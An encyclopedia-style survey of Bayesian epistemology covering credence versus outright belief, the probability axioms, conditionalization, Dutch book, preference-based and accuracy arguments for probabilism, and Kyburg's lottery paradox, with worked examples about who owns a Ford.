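# Degrees of belief and outright belief in Bayesian epistemology

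## Degrees of belief, outright belief and the question of how they relate

Bayesian epistemologists use probabilities to describe a person's opinions. They assign a number between 0 and 1 to each proposition the person has a view about, such as that it will rain tomorrow. This number is the person's credence, or degree of belief. It is 1 if the person is certain that it will rain, 0 if the person is certain that it will not, and in between if the person is uncertain. But people also simply believe things, with no number in mind, and epistemologists have disagreed for more than half a century about how this outright belief relates to credence.

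To believe something outright is to regard it as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give examples such as believing that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. They also connect belief with action, as when Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. People often say "I believe that…" to profess a faith-like conviction or to signal that they are not quite sure, but epistemologists use "belief" in neither of these senses.

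A subway rider can have both outright beliefs and degrees of belief. In an example from Genin's *Full & Partial Belief*, a rider who believes that the A train is running express uses that as a premise in her planning, so she will plan to take it to Harlem but try to catch the local for the Museum of Natural History. A veteran rider may be more confident that the A train will run local next weekend than that it will run local next rush hour. Confidence can also vary among the things a person believes. Jackson, in the 2020 survey *The relationship between belief and credence*, reports believing both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with credences of about 0.9999 and 0.9.

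One can take only three outright attitudes to a proposition: belief, disbelief (belief in its negation) and suspension of judgement. Credence can take infinitely many values. Traditional epistemologists mostly study belief, while formal epistemologists mostly study credence. Jackson points out that if either attitude turned out not to exist, this would cast doubt on the research on it.

### Credences as probabilities

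Philosophers dispute what the number measures. Genin lists several candidates, including a person's level of confidence, their readiness to assent in conversation and how much evidence it would take to make them give up the proposition. An old tradition interprets the number in terms of the bets a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats credence as a theoretical quantity, distinct from the bets that help to measure it, because a cautious person may turn down a large bet at odds she considers fair.

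The mathematics is simpler. Start with a set W of possible worlds, where each world settles everything relevant to the matter in hand. A proposition is a set of worlds, the ones in which it is true. Credences are probabilities if they satisfy three axioms:

- Pr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Pr(W) = 1, so a proposition true in every world gets credence 1.
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

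Probabilism is the thesis that a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms. It is a standard for opinion, not a description of how people think. Its defenders, from Frank Ramsey in 1926 onwards, have argued for it using considerations about betting and accuracy.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the axioms. A visitor wonders who in an office owns a certain Ford. Either Alice owns it, Bob does, or nobody in the office does, and exactly one of these is true. The visitor's credences are 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody. By additivity, her credence that somebody in the office owns the car must be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and her credence that Alice does not own it must be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

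Now she learns that the Ford is not Alice's. To work out her new credences she needs the notion of conditional probability:

Pr(A | E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E), provided Pr(E) is greater than 0.

Under conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing more should make her new credence in A equal to her old credence in A given E. She rules out the worlds in which E is false and scales up her credences in the rest until they add to 1. In the visitor example, the remaining worlds had a total credence of 0.4, so the credence for Bob rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and for nobody to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

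| Proposition | Credence before | Credence after learning it is not Alice's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice owns the Ford | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob owns it | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Nobody in the office owns it | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Alice or Bob owns it | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| It is not Bob's | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| It is not Alice's | 0.4 | 1 |

Both before and after the news, it was three times as likely that Bob owned the Ford as that nobody in the office did. The most important row is the fourth, where the visitor's confidence that somebody in the office owned the Ford fell from 0.9 to 0.75. The news was compatible with somebody there owning it, but it ruled out the likeliest owner.

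The visitor's credence that the car is Bob's, given that it is not Alice's, is easy to confuse with her credence in the proposition "if it is not Alice's, it is Bob's", but the two differ. Logicians ordinarily read that proposition as a material conditional, which is false only if nobody in the office owns the car. Her initial credence in it is therefore 0.9, while her conditional credence is 0.75. Credence in the material conditional can never be lower than the conditional credence, because Pr(if E then H) equals Pr(not-E) + Pr(E) × Pr(H | E), and this sum is never smaller than Pr(H | E). Here it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

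Conditionalization applies only when the person becomes certain of what she learns and forgets nothing meanwhile. For less decisive evidence, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which keeps the conditional credences fixed and weights them by the new credences in the evidence. Suppose an unreliable colleague mutters that the Ford isn't Alice's, and this raises the visitor's credence in that proposition from 0.4 to 0.8. Her credence in Bob becomes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and her credences in Alice and in nobody become 0.2 each.

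### Outright belief and logic

The standards that philosophers usually propose for outright belief come from logic rather than arithmetic. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true in at least one possible world. A set can be inconsistent even if every pair of beliefs in it is consistent. For example, someone might believe that Alice or Bob owns the Ford, that Bob does not own it, and that Alice does not own it. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not.

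Closure is the requirement that a rational person believe whatever follows logically from their beliefs taken together. If the visitor believes that Alice or Bob owns the Ford and that it is not Bob's, closure requires her to believe that it is Alice's. Beliefs that are consistent and closed are deductively cogent. In other words, a cogent person has one strongest belief, which is true in at least one world, and believes exactly the propositions that follow from it.

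With three worlds, there are seven candidates for that strongest belief, and so seven cogent states of belief about the Ford, but there are infinitely many ways to distribute credences over the same worlds. Anyone who wants to derive a person's beliefs from their credences has to map all of these distributions onto the seven states or give up cogency. Giving up cogency is a serious option. In the inference just described, the premises have credences of 0.9 and 0.7, but the conclusion has a credence of only 0.6. Because a conclusion can have a lower credence than any of its premises, closure conflicts with any rule that counts a proposition as believed when its credence reaches a fixed threshold below 1, as Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 with the case of a lottery.

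A person who met both sets of standards would give credence 1 to every logical truth and believe it, however long its proof. Real people do neither, so most of this work concerns an idealized reasoner.

### What belief is, and what it is rational to believe

Jackson argues for separating two questions about how belief relates to credence. The descriptive question is what kind of state an outright belief is, and whether it is anything over and above a person's credences. The normative question is what it is rational for someone to believe, given that their credences are rational.

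On the threshold view, believing a proposition outright is the same thing as having a credence in it at or above some level. According to the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition outright exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it at or above some level. Some authors use "Lockean thesis" for both claims. Suppose the level is 0.8, and a visitor has a rational credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns the Ford but does not believe it. This is impossible if the threshold view is right, but if only the Lockean thesis is right, it is possible and she is making a mistake.

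Jackson points out that the Lockean thesis adds nothing to the threshold view if both use the same level, since no one could then have the credence and lack the belief. The normative thesis is substantive only if a person can have one attitude without the other, so it fits most naturally with the view that belief and credence are distinct states. A defender of the threshold view could avoid this problem by setting a low level for having a belief and a higher one for having it rationally, though Jackson knows of nobody who defends that combination.

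The norms also raise a question of priority. The rules for credence may come first, so that a rational person follows them and then believes whatever is probable enough. Beliefs may instead come first and determine which possibilities a person takes seriously when assigning credences. Or each attitude may have its own rules, with logic governing belief and the probability axioms governing credence. None of these positions follows automatically from a view about what belief is.

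### What "reduces to" can mean, and the main positions

On the descriptive side the usual phrasing is that belief does or does not "reduce to" credence. The phrase has at least three meanings.

The claim that belief reduces to credence is most plainly read as an identity claim, on which beliefs are credences of a certain kind, as water is H₂O. But identity is symmetric, and people who say that belief reduces to credence usually mean that credence is the more basic of the two. A weaker reading is that belief supervenes on credence, meaning that there can be no difference in belief without a difference in credence. The strongest of the three readings is grounding, on which people have the beliefs they have *because* of their credences. Grounding generally implies supervenience, but supervenience can hold where neither state explains the other.

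If the credence needed for belief rises with the stakes, two visitors could both have a credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns the Ford, but only the one with less at stake would believe it. On such a theory, belief does not supervene on credence alone, though it may supervene on credence and stakes together.

The views in dispute can all be put in terms of that visitor and her credence of 0.9.

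- **Belief is high credence.** She believes that somebody in the office owns the car if 0.9 reaches the required level.
- **Belief is certainty.** She does not believe it, because outright belief is credence 1.
- **Belief can be eliminated.** Once her credences are on record there is no further state of belief to describe, or none that a theory of rationality needs.
- **The two are separate.** This is dualism: she has credences and she has beliefs, and neither kind of state reduces to the other.
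- **Credence is a kind of belief.** Her credence of 0.9 is itself made out of outright belief, for example the belief that the probability is 0.9.

Richard Holton takes the reverse of the eliminativist view about belief, arguing that people cannot form credences at all. Dualism leaves open how far belief and credence diverge. On what Jackson calls weak dualism, high credence and belief always occur together but are distinct. On strong dualism, a person could believe a proposition while having a low credence in it. Weak dualism differs from reductionism only if reduction requires more than supervenience, because two states that never vary independently already satisfy supervenience.

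### Locke and Hume

Two of the modern theories are named after much older philosophers. Well before either of them wrote, theologians and philosophers used the term "moral certainty" for confidence that falls short of proof but is good enough to live by. The medieval theologian Jean Gerson coined the term, and Descartes later adopted it (Hubert 2023, *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*).

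In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke replaced the single category of belief with a scale. He held that people ought to proportion their assent to the evidence, and listed the resulting states of mind as "belief, conjecture, guess, doubt, wavering, distrust, disbelief". Belief is one range on this scale, which is the idea Richard Foley had in mind when he named the Lockean thesis in 1993. The resemblance is loose, since Locke put no number on the point where conjecture becomes belief and thought it "impossible to reduce to precise rules" the degrees in which people assent. Some of his other remarks fit less easily with a scale. He wrote that the best-attested probabilities govern thought and action as fully as a demonstration does, and that people who lack knowledge must still settle on one side or the other because they have to act.

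David Hume also held that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", in the *Enquiry* (Renascence Editions text). His *Treatise* of 1739 addresses a different question, what believing is. Two people read the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history. Both take in the same ideas in the same order, but only one believes them. Hume argued, in *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, that the difference must therefore lie in how they conceive the ideas, not in which ideas they conceive. This is close to the opposite of the proposal that a credence is a belief with a probability in its content. Hume confessed that he could scarcely find a word for the difference, and offered "force, or vivacity, or solidity, or firmness, or steadiness". Force and vivacity suggest a matter of degree. Hannes Leitgeb, in work published from 2013 on, took up steadiness and identified rational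 belief with a credence that stays high when the person learns new things compatible with what they believe.

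## Why degrees of belief should be probabilities, 1926–1998

Locke and Hume both held that assent varies in strength, but neither gave a reason why degrees of assent should add up the way probabilities do. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, offered one in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, a year after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar argument, and both men started from betting. Later defenders of probabilism also argued from a person's preferences and, in 1998, from the accuracy of her opinions.

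### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. If she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

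A bet's betting quotient is its price divided by its prize. De Finetti identified a person's credence in a proposition with the quotient at which she would take either side of a bet on it. According to the Dutch book theorem, if someone's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss.

The proof takes the axioms one at a time. Someone with a negative quotient for a proposition would pay a bookmaker to take a ticket from her, and might then have to pay out the prize as well. Someone with a quotient of 0.9 for a logical truth would sell a ticket for 90 cents and be sure to pay out $1 on it. For additivity, suppose the visitor wondering who owns the Ford has quotients of 0.6 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, but only 0.8 for "Alice or Bob". The bookmaker sells her the two single tickets for 90 cents and buys the combined ticket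 from her for 80. If Alice or Bob owns the car, she wins $1 on one ticket and owes the bookmaker $1 on the combined one. If neither does, no ticket pays out. Either way she loses 10 cents.

This would be no reason to obey the axioms if obeying them left a person just as exposed. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Every bet at such quotients has an expected value of zero, so any finite collection of them does too, whereas a collection that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. The theorem holds only if "sure" losses exclude those that depend on contingent facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person with credence 0.9 in something that happens to be a known truth will certainly lose by betting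 against it, even if her credences obey the axioms.

The obvious objection is that nobody has to bet. The woman may decline the tickets, or never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek added that she might as easily meet a generous one, who buys both tickets from her for $1.20 and leaves her 20 cents up whatever the weather. He called this a Czech book, and it seems to show that violating the axioms can lead to a sure gain as easily as a sure loss. He answered that people should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 can then also make a sure gain, by buying both tickets at 40 cents each. Sure gains are therefore open to everybody, but only people who violate the axioms face sure losses.

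Adding bets together also raises a problem. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he would then risk having to walk home. Nothing is wrong with his credences. Stating the prizes in units of value instead of dollars deals with this case, but the argument then depends on a theory of value as well as a theory of belief.

Many defenders concede all this and treat the bookmaker as an illustration. Ramsey mentioned him only in passing, and complained mainly that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two rain tickets together amount to a dollar, yet the woman pays $1.20 for them, though she would never pay $1.20 for a dollar. On this reading, her fault is that she values the same thing in two ways, and the lost money is only a sign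 of it.

This argument is better, but it has a weakness. The usual way to value a bet is to multiply each possible payoff by one's credence in it and add the results. With the woman's credences, a rain ticket bought for 60 cents is worth 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12, so she should turn it down. She breaks even at 50 cents, and two tickets at that price cost exactly the dollar they return. She would break even at 60 cents only if her chance of losing were set at 1 − 0.6, which assumes that her credences in rain and no rain add to 1. Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the argument therefore assumes much of its conclusion. It still works against the visitor whose credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, provided that her credence in each proposition and her credence in its negation add to 1.

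A more basic objection is that a price for a bet measures willingness to act, which need not match confidence. Someone may know that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but have no idea which. She may be equally confident of each, yet know that 50 cents cannot be a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the formula is true. In 1979 Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pressed a related point, that whether a person would lose money on her opinions has no bearing on whether they are true. Ramsey might not have been much troubled by this. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, he replaced his earlier psychological reading of credence with one on which the laws of probability are a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

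### Credences recovered from preferences

Ramsey thought betting for money was a sound but crude way to measure belief, since a dollar matters less to the rich and some people enjoy gambling. He wanted a method that did not take a unit of value for granted. One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask. The surer he is, the shorter the distance he will walk. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and the longest walk he would accept is a loss of 3 units. Going on without asking has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), where p is his credence that he is on the right road. He is indifferent when this equals 3, so p is 0.7.

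Ramsey's construction of units of value starts with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. If she prefers one prize to another but does not mind which she gets on heads and which on tails, her credence in heads is one half. The coin can then be used to measure value, because a third prize lies midway between the first two if she is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for them. Repeatedly finding midpoints produces a scale. Her credence in any other proposition follows from one more comparison. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth 70 on this scale for certain and a gamble that yields 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not, her credence in rain is (70 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.7.

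Ramsey only sketched the proof that this always works. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, published a full one of his own in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage distinguished states of the world, outcomes, and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. He laid down seven axioms about preferences among acts. They include the following:

- Of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and her preferences are transitive.
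- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage named this the sure-thing principle.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- She can divide the states into events so improbable that attaching any given outcome to one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

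A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximizing expected utility. If a person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability measure, and a utility function, such that the person prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. The utility function is fixed except for its zero and its unit, like a temperature scale. The theorem needs no premise about bookmakers or money.

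Probabilism doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the theorem concerns how a person can be described, not what is in her head. Lyle Zynda illustrated the problem in 2000 by replacing the probability p in Savage's representation with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and replacing expected utility with a rule that first converts b back to p. The new description predicts all the same choices, but b is not a probability: a certainty gets 10, and the value for two exclusive alternatives is the sum of their separate values minus 1. An argument for probabilism therefore also needs a reason to suppose that the person has p rather than b.

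One reply is that b is only p in other units, as Fahrenheit is Celsius in other units, and that the interesting claim does not depend on which numbers we use. That reply seems right, but it does not address rivals in which the utilities change along with the beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it stays dry. Her credence in rain may be 0.5, with a dollar worth the same to her in either case. Or her credence in rain may be 0.75, with a dollar worth a third as much to her when it rains, since 0.75 × 1/3 equals 0.25 × 1. Savage obtained a unique probability by assuming that outcomes keep their value from state to state, and nothing in her choices shows whether they do. So the theorems determine a person's credences only if we first decide how to interpret her desires. Defenders answer that this is normal for theoretical quantities and that we should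 believe the simplest description that also fits her testimony and her evidence.

### Accuracy

The arguments from bets and from preferences both aim to show that credences that violate the probability axioms are a poor guide to action. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) wanted an argument that would persuade someone who cared only about representing the world accurately.

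Joyce began by contrasting outright belief with credence. An outright belief is either right or wrong, with no degrees of wrongness, while a credence is more like an estimate. Someone who guesses how many hits a batter will get in ten attempts is aiming at the exact number, so a guess of two is as wrong if the batter gets three as if he gets ten. An estimate is better the closer it is, so 3.27 hits can be a good estimate even though it is certain not to be exactly right. Joyce proposed that a credence in a proposition is an estimate of its truth value, where truth is 1 and falsehood is 0.

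The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a rule in 1950 for scoring forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain", and the same rule can measure how far credences are from the truth. For each proposition, take the difference between the credence and the truth value and square it, then add up the squares. Low scores are good. (Joyce divides the total by the number of propositions, which halves the figures below and changes nothing else.)

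| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.52 whether or not it rains, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50. The woman can therefore know, without any evidence about rain, that the second pair is closer to the truth. Likewise, 0.7 and 0.3 are closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.2 in either case. De Finetti had already proved that for any pair that violates the axioms, some pair that obeys them is closer to the truth whether or not it rains. The reason is geometrical. If the two credences are plotted as a point on a plane, the possible truths are the corners (1, 0)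 and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the axioms lie on the line segment between them. For any point off the segment, the nearest point on it is closer to both corners.

De Finetti and Savage had used the rule as a game, fining a player who cared only about money. They could pick any fine they liked. Joyce could not, because an argument about accuracy has to use a measure of accuracy. Roger Rosenkrantz had tried in 1981 to single out the squared measure by requiring that people minimize their expected inaccuracy, but as Joyce objected, the notion of an expectation makes sense only for someone whose credences already obey the axioms. Joyce instead set six conditions on any reasonable measure:

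- **Structure.** Inaccuracy is never negative, changes continuously as credences change, and grows without limit as credences move away from the truth values.
- **Extensionality.** It depends only on the credences and the truth values.
- **Dominance.** Moving one credence closer to the truth value, with the others left alone, always reduces it.
- **Normality.** Two sets of credences that are equally far from the truth on every proposition, each in its own world, are equally inaccurate.
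- **Weak Convexity.** If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- **Symmetry.** If two sets are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards one is just as inaccurate as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other.

Joyce proved that, on any measure meeting these conditions, for every set of credences that violates the axioms there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world. His proof generalizes the picture on the plane. It uses the inaccuracy measure to define a distance, then finds the probability function nearest to the original credences.

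Extensionality may look too strict. Suppose Copernicus was as sure that the earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, since the pull of the moon and the other planets disturbs the path, so Extensionality counts their credences as equally inaccurate, even though an ellipse is closer to the truth. Joyce replied that Kepler's other opinions were more accurate, because confidence in an ellipse leads to confidence in many truths, such as that the earth's distance from the sun varies with the seasons.

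Dominance rules out calibration, a measure of accuracy that some probabilists had favoured. A person's credences are perfectly calibrated if half of the propositions to which she gives 0.5 are true, three quarters of those to which she gives 0.75, and so on. In Joyce's counterexample, two of four propositions are true, so someone who gives 0.5 to all four is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 1 to each truth, 0.1 to one falsehood and 0 to the other is not perfectly calibrated, although each of her credences is closer to the truth.

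Critics have concentrated on Weak Convexity and Symmetry. Patrick Maher pointed out in 2002 that a simple measure, the sum of the absolute differences without squaring, violates both. It gives 1.0 to credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and also to credences of 0.5 in each, so moving from the first pair to the second is no longer an improvement. If the visitor gives a third each to Alice, Bob and nobody, her differences add to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3. If she gives 0 to all three, they add to 1. On this measure the sensible credences are further from the truth than the absurd ones, whichever alternative is true.

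The plain difference can be rejected as a measure without appealing to the axioms for three alternatives. If someone has credence 0.6 in rain, her expected plain difference for a credence of x is 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x, which is 0.6 − 0.2x. This is smallest when x is 1, so by her own opinion she should become certain of rain with no new evidence. If the differences are squared, the expected score is lowest at 0.6. A measure is strictly proper if, when expected scores are calculated with any probability function, that function scores better than every alternative. The squared measure is strictly proper. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that continuous, strictly proper measures which add up scores proposition by proposition all yield the same verdict against credences that violate the axioms. The argument no longer needs Weak Convexity or Symmetry, but it now assumes that the measure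 should favor every probability function in this way, which someone who doubts probabilism may not accept.

In an unpublished paper, Aaron Bronfman identified a remaining gap for people who think that several measures of accuracy are equally good. Each measure may supply a better alternative to a given set of credences without any single alternative being better on all the measures. Joyce allows that accuracy may be too vague to pick out one measure, so the point applies to his own view.

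### Betting and learning

None of these arguments concerns change of opinion. Someone could obey the axioms on Monday and on Tuesday and get from one day's credences to the other's by whim. In the 1970s Paul Teller published a betting argument for conditionalization which he credited to David Lewis, and it can be worked through with the Ford. The visitor, with her original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, will soon learn whether the car is Alice's. If it is not, conditionalization would again take her credence in Bob to 0.75, but she plans to stop at 0.5. A bookmaker who knows of the plan sells her three tickets at prices she regards as fair:

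| Ticket pays if… | Prize | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob owns the Ford | $100 | $30 |
| Alice owns it | $75 | $45 |
| Alice does not own it | $25 | $10 |

She has paid $85. If the car is Alice's, she collects $75 and has lost $10. If it is not, she collects $25 and sells the ticket on Bob back to the bookmaker for $50, which is now her fair price, so she again has $75 and has lost $10. If she had planned to raise her credence above 0.75, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that people who plan to conditionalize are safe from such strategies.

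The Dutch book argument for conditionalization applies only to plans for revising credences. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that no betting strategy can exploit a person merely because she did not reach her new credences by conditionalization, as long as those credences are themselves probabilities. The bookmaker has to know beforehand how she will revise her credences, so the strategy does not work against someone who has no settled plan and makes up her mind after seeing the evidence.

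It also matters what she might have learned instead. Suppose she is going to learn exactly one thing, either that the car is not Alice's or that it is not Bob's. Her credence that nobody in the office owns it is now 0.1. Conditionalizing will raise it to 0.25 if she learns that the car is not Alice's, and to about 0.14 if she learns that it is not Bob's. So the bookmaker can buy from her today, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if nobody owns the car, and sell it back to her for at least $14 once she has learned one of these things. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that conditionalizers can lose in this way whenever the possible pieces of evidence overlap, so the betting argument supports conditionalization only when they do not overlap.

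A parallel argument for the principle of Reflection seems to prove too much. Reflection requires that a person's credence in a proposition, given that she will later have credence r in it, be r. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates it. David Christensen then imagined someone who has taken a drug that will make him sure, in an hour, that he can fly. He should not defer to that later opinion, yet a bookmaker could make money from his refusal. It is therefore not always a fault to be exploitable by bets made at different times, and a defender of the argument for conditionalization needs to explain why it is a fault for someone who does not conditionalize.

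The ratio formula for conditional probability also fails when the evidence had a prior probability of 0, as when someone learns the exact value of a continuous quantity. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extended both theorems to many such cases.

### Whether people have credences

The probability axioms demand credence 1 in every logical truth, which is a very strong requirement. The betting argument implies that a mathematician with credence 0.7 in an unproved theorem is irrational, since someone who had the proof could win money from her for certain. The accuracy argument implies the same, because a credence of 1 is closer to the truth in every logically possible world. But she does not know that, and 0.7 may be just what her evidence supports. Richard Pettigrew has suggested counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in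 every world that is possible as far as the person can tell. This permits the mathematician's credence but weakens the axiom. The more common response is that the axioms describe an ideal. It would be odd to think that she could become more rational by having no opinion about the theorem at all.

Assigning a precise number to every proposition is a further idealization, which Joyce calls a "useful fiction". John Maynard Keynes, whose theory of probability Ramsey was criticizing in 1926, had held in 1921 that some degrees of belief can only be ranked and that some pairs cannot be compared at all. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case that illustrates the problem without relying on introspection. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or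 yellow". No probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

Many philosophers respond by representing a person's opinion with a set of probability functions. For the urn, every function in the set gives red 1/3, but they give black anything from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who judges each bet by its worst case in the set will make the choices Ellsberg described. Adam Elga objected in 2010 with a pair of bets, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the opposite. Anyone who takes both makes $5 for certain. Someone whose credence in the hypothesis ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may see nothing wrong with refusing the first and then the second. Elga concluded that credences should be sharp. Defenders of imprecise credences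 can answer that the fault is in how the person plans across the two offers, not in her opinion about the hypothesis.

A harder problem is that, in experiments, people violate the axioms even on very easy propositions. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who was concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% picked the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the axioms the second cannot be more probable than the first. When they instead asked 60 people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still picked the second.

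The wording of a question can change the result a great deal. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in a health survey of men, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. This suggests that many people who make the error know the rule but fail to see that it applies. These results don't refute probabilism as a standard for opinion, but they are awkward for anyone who defines credences by a representation theorem, since the theorem doesn't cover the preferences of a person who prefers the bet on the conjunction.

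In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek rejected accounts of degrees of belief in terms of betting, and in terms of preferences more generally. Their best-known example is a Zen monk who is surer of some things than of others but has no preferences at all, and so none that could reveal his credences. Eriksson and Hájek proposed treating degree of belief as a primitive concept, which people come to understand through the theories that use it rather than through a definition. This allows the monk to have credences, but it gives up the hope that an analysis of what credences are would by itself show why they should be probabilities. The norms then have to come from somewhere else, such as Joyce's concern with accuracy.

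Comparativists also doubt that numerical degrees of belief are basic. For them, the basic facts are that a person is more confident of one thing than of another, or equally confident of both. Stefánsson (2016) argues that such comparisons are psychologically real but numerical degrees of belief are not, and that probabilism is fundamentally a set of constraints on the comparisons. Miriam Bowen defended comparativism in *Synthese* in 2026. Schwarz explains in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* that, on this approach, if a person's comparisons meet certain formal conditions, exactly one probability measure fits them, and that measure is her credence. The scale from 0 to 1 is then a convention. Schwarz finds the approach attractive but says comparativists still have to explain what being more confident consists in, and suspects that the explanation will bring back dispositions to act.

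The measure is unique only if the formal conditions are demanding. The visitor ranks Alice above "Bob or nobody", that above Bob, and Bob above nobody. Credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit this ranking, but so do 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To say that she is twice as confident in Alice as in Bob, a comparativist needs more comparisons, for example that she is as confident that Bob owns the car as she is that both Alice owns it and an unrelated fair coin lands heads. Stefánsson (2017) argues in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism* that at least some comparativists can make sense of "twice as confident" from comparisons alone. Someone with few opinions will lack the comparisons needed to fix the ratio. And no probability measure fits the ranking of a person who is more confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Comparativists who identify credence with the measure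 must say either that this person has no credences or that her credences are another kind of number.

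## The lottery and preface paradoxes, 1961–2006

The lottery case, which shows a conflict between closure and the threshold rule for rational belief, first appeared in print in 1961, in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* by the American philosopher Henry Kyburg. It became better known than most of the rest of the book.

### Kyburg's lottery

For any threshold t below 1, there is a whole number n for which 1 − 1/n is at least t. If t is 0.99, n can be 100, and if t is 0.999999, n can be a million. Suppose a woman knows that a lottery has n tickets with equal chances and that exactly one will win.

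1. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 1 − 1/n. This is at least t, so by the threshold rule it is rational for her to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same goes for every other ticket.
3. By closure, it is rational for her to believe that all n tickets will lose.
4. She is certain that one ticket will win, so it is rational for her to believe that as well.
5. The beliefs in steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

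So the threshold rule, closure and the requirement of consistency cannot all be right. Raising the threshold, short of 1, doesn't help, because a bigger lottery brings back the conflict. A threshold of 1 avoids it, since no ticket is certain to lose. The argument uses only half of the Lockean thesis, that a high credence is enough for rational belief. The other half, that rational belief needs a high credence, conflicts with closure even if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, because the agent's credence that every ticket will lose is 0.

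Kyburg gave up closure, denying that someone who may believe each of two things may always believe both together. In 1970 he named the assumption he rejected "conjunctivitis". Makinson (2012) recalls in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* that Kyburg had already considered believing only what is certain, and had objected that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

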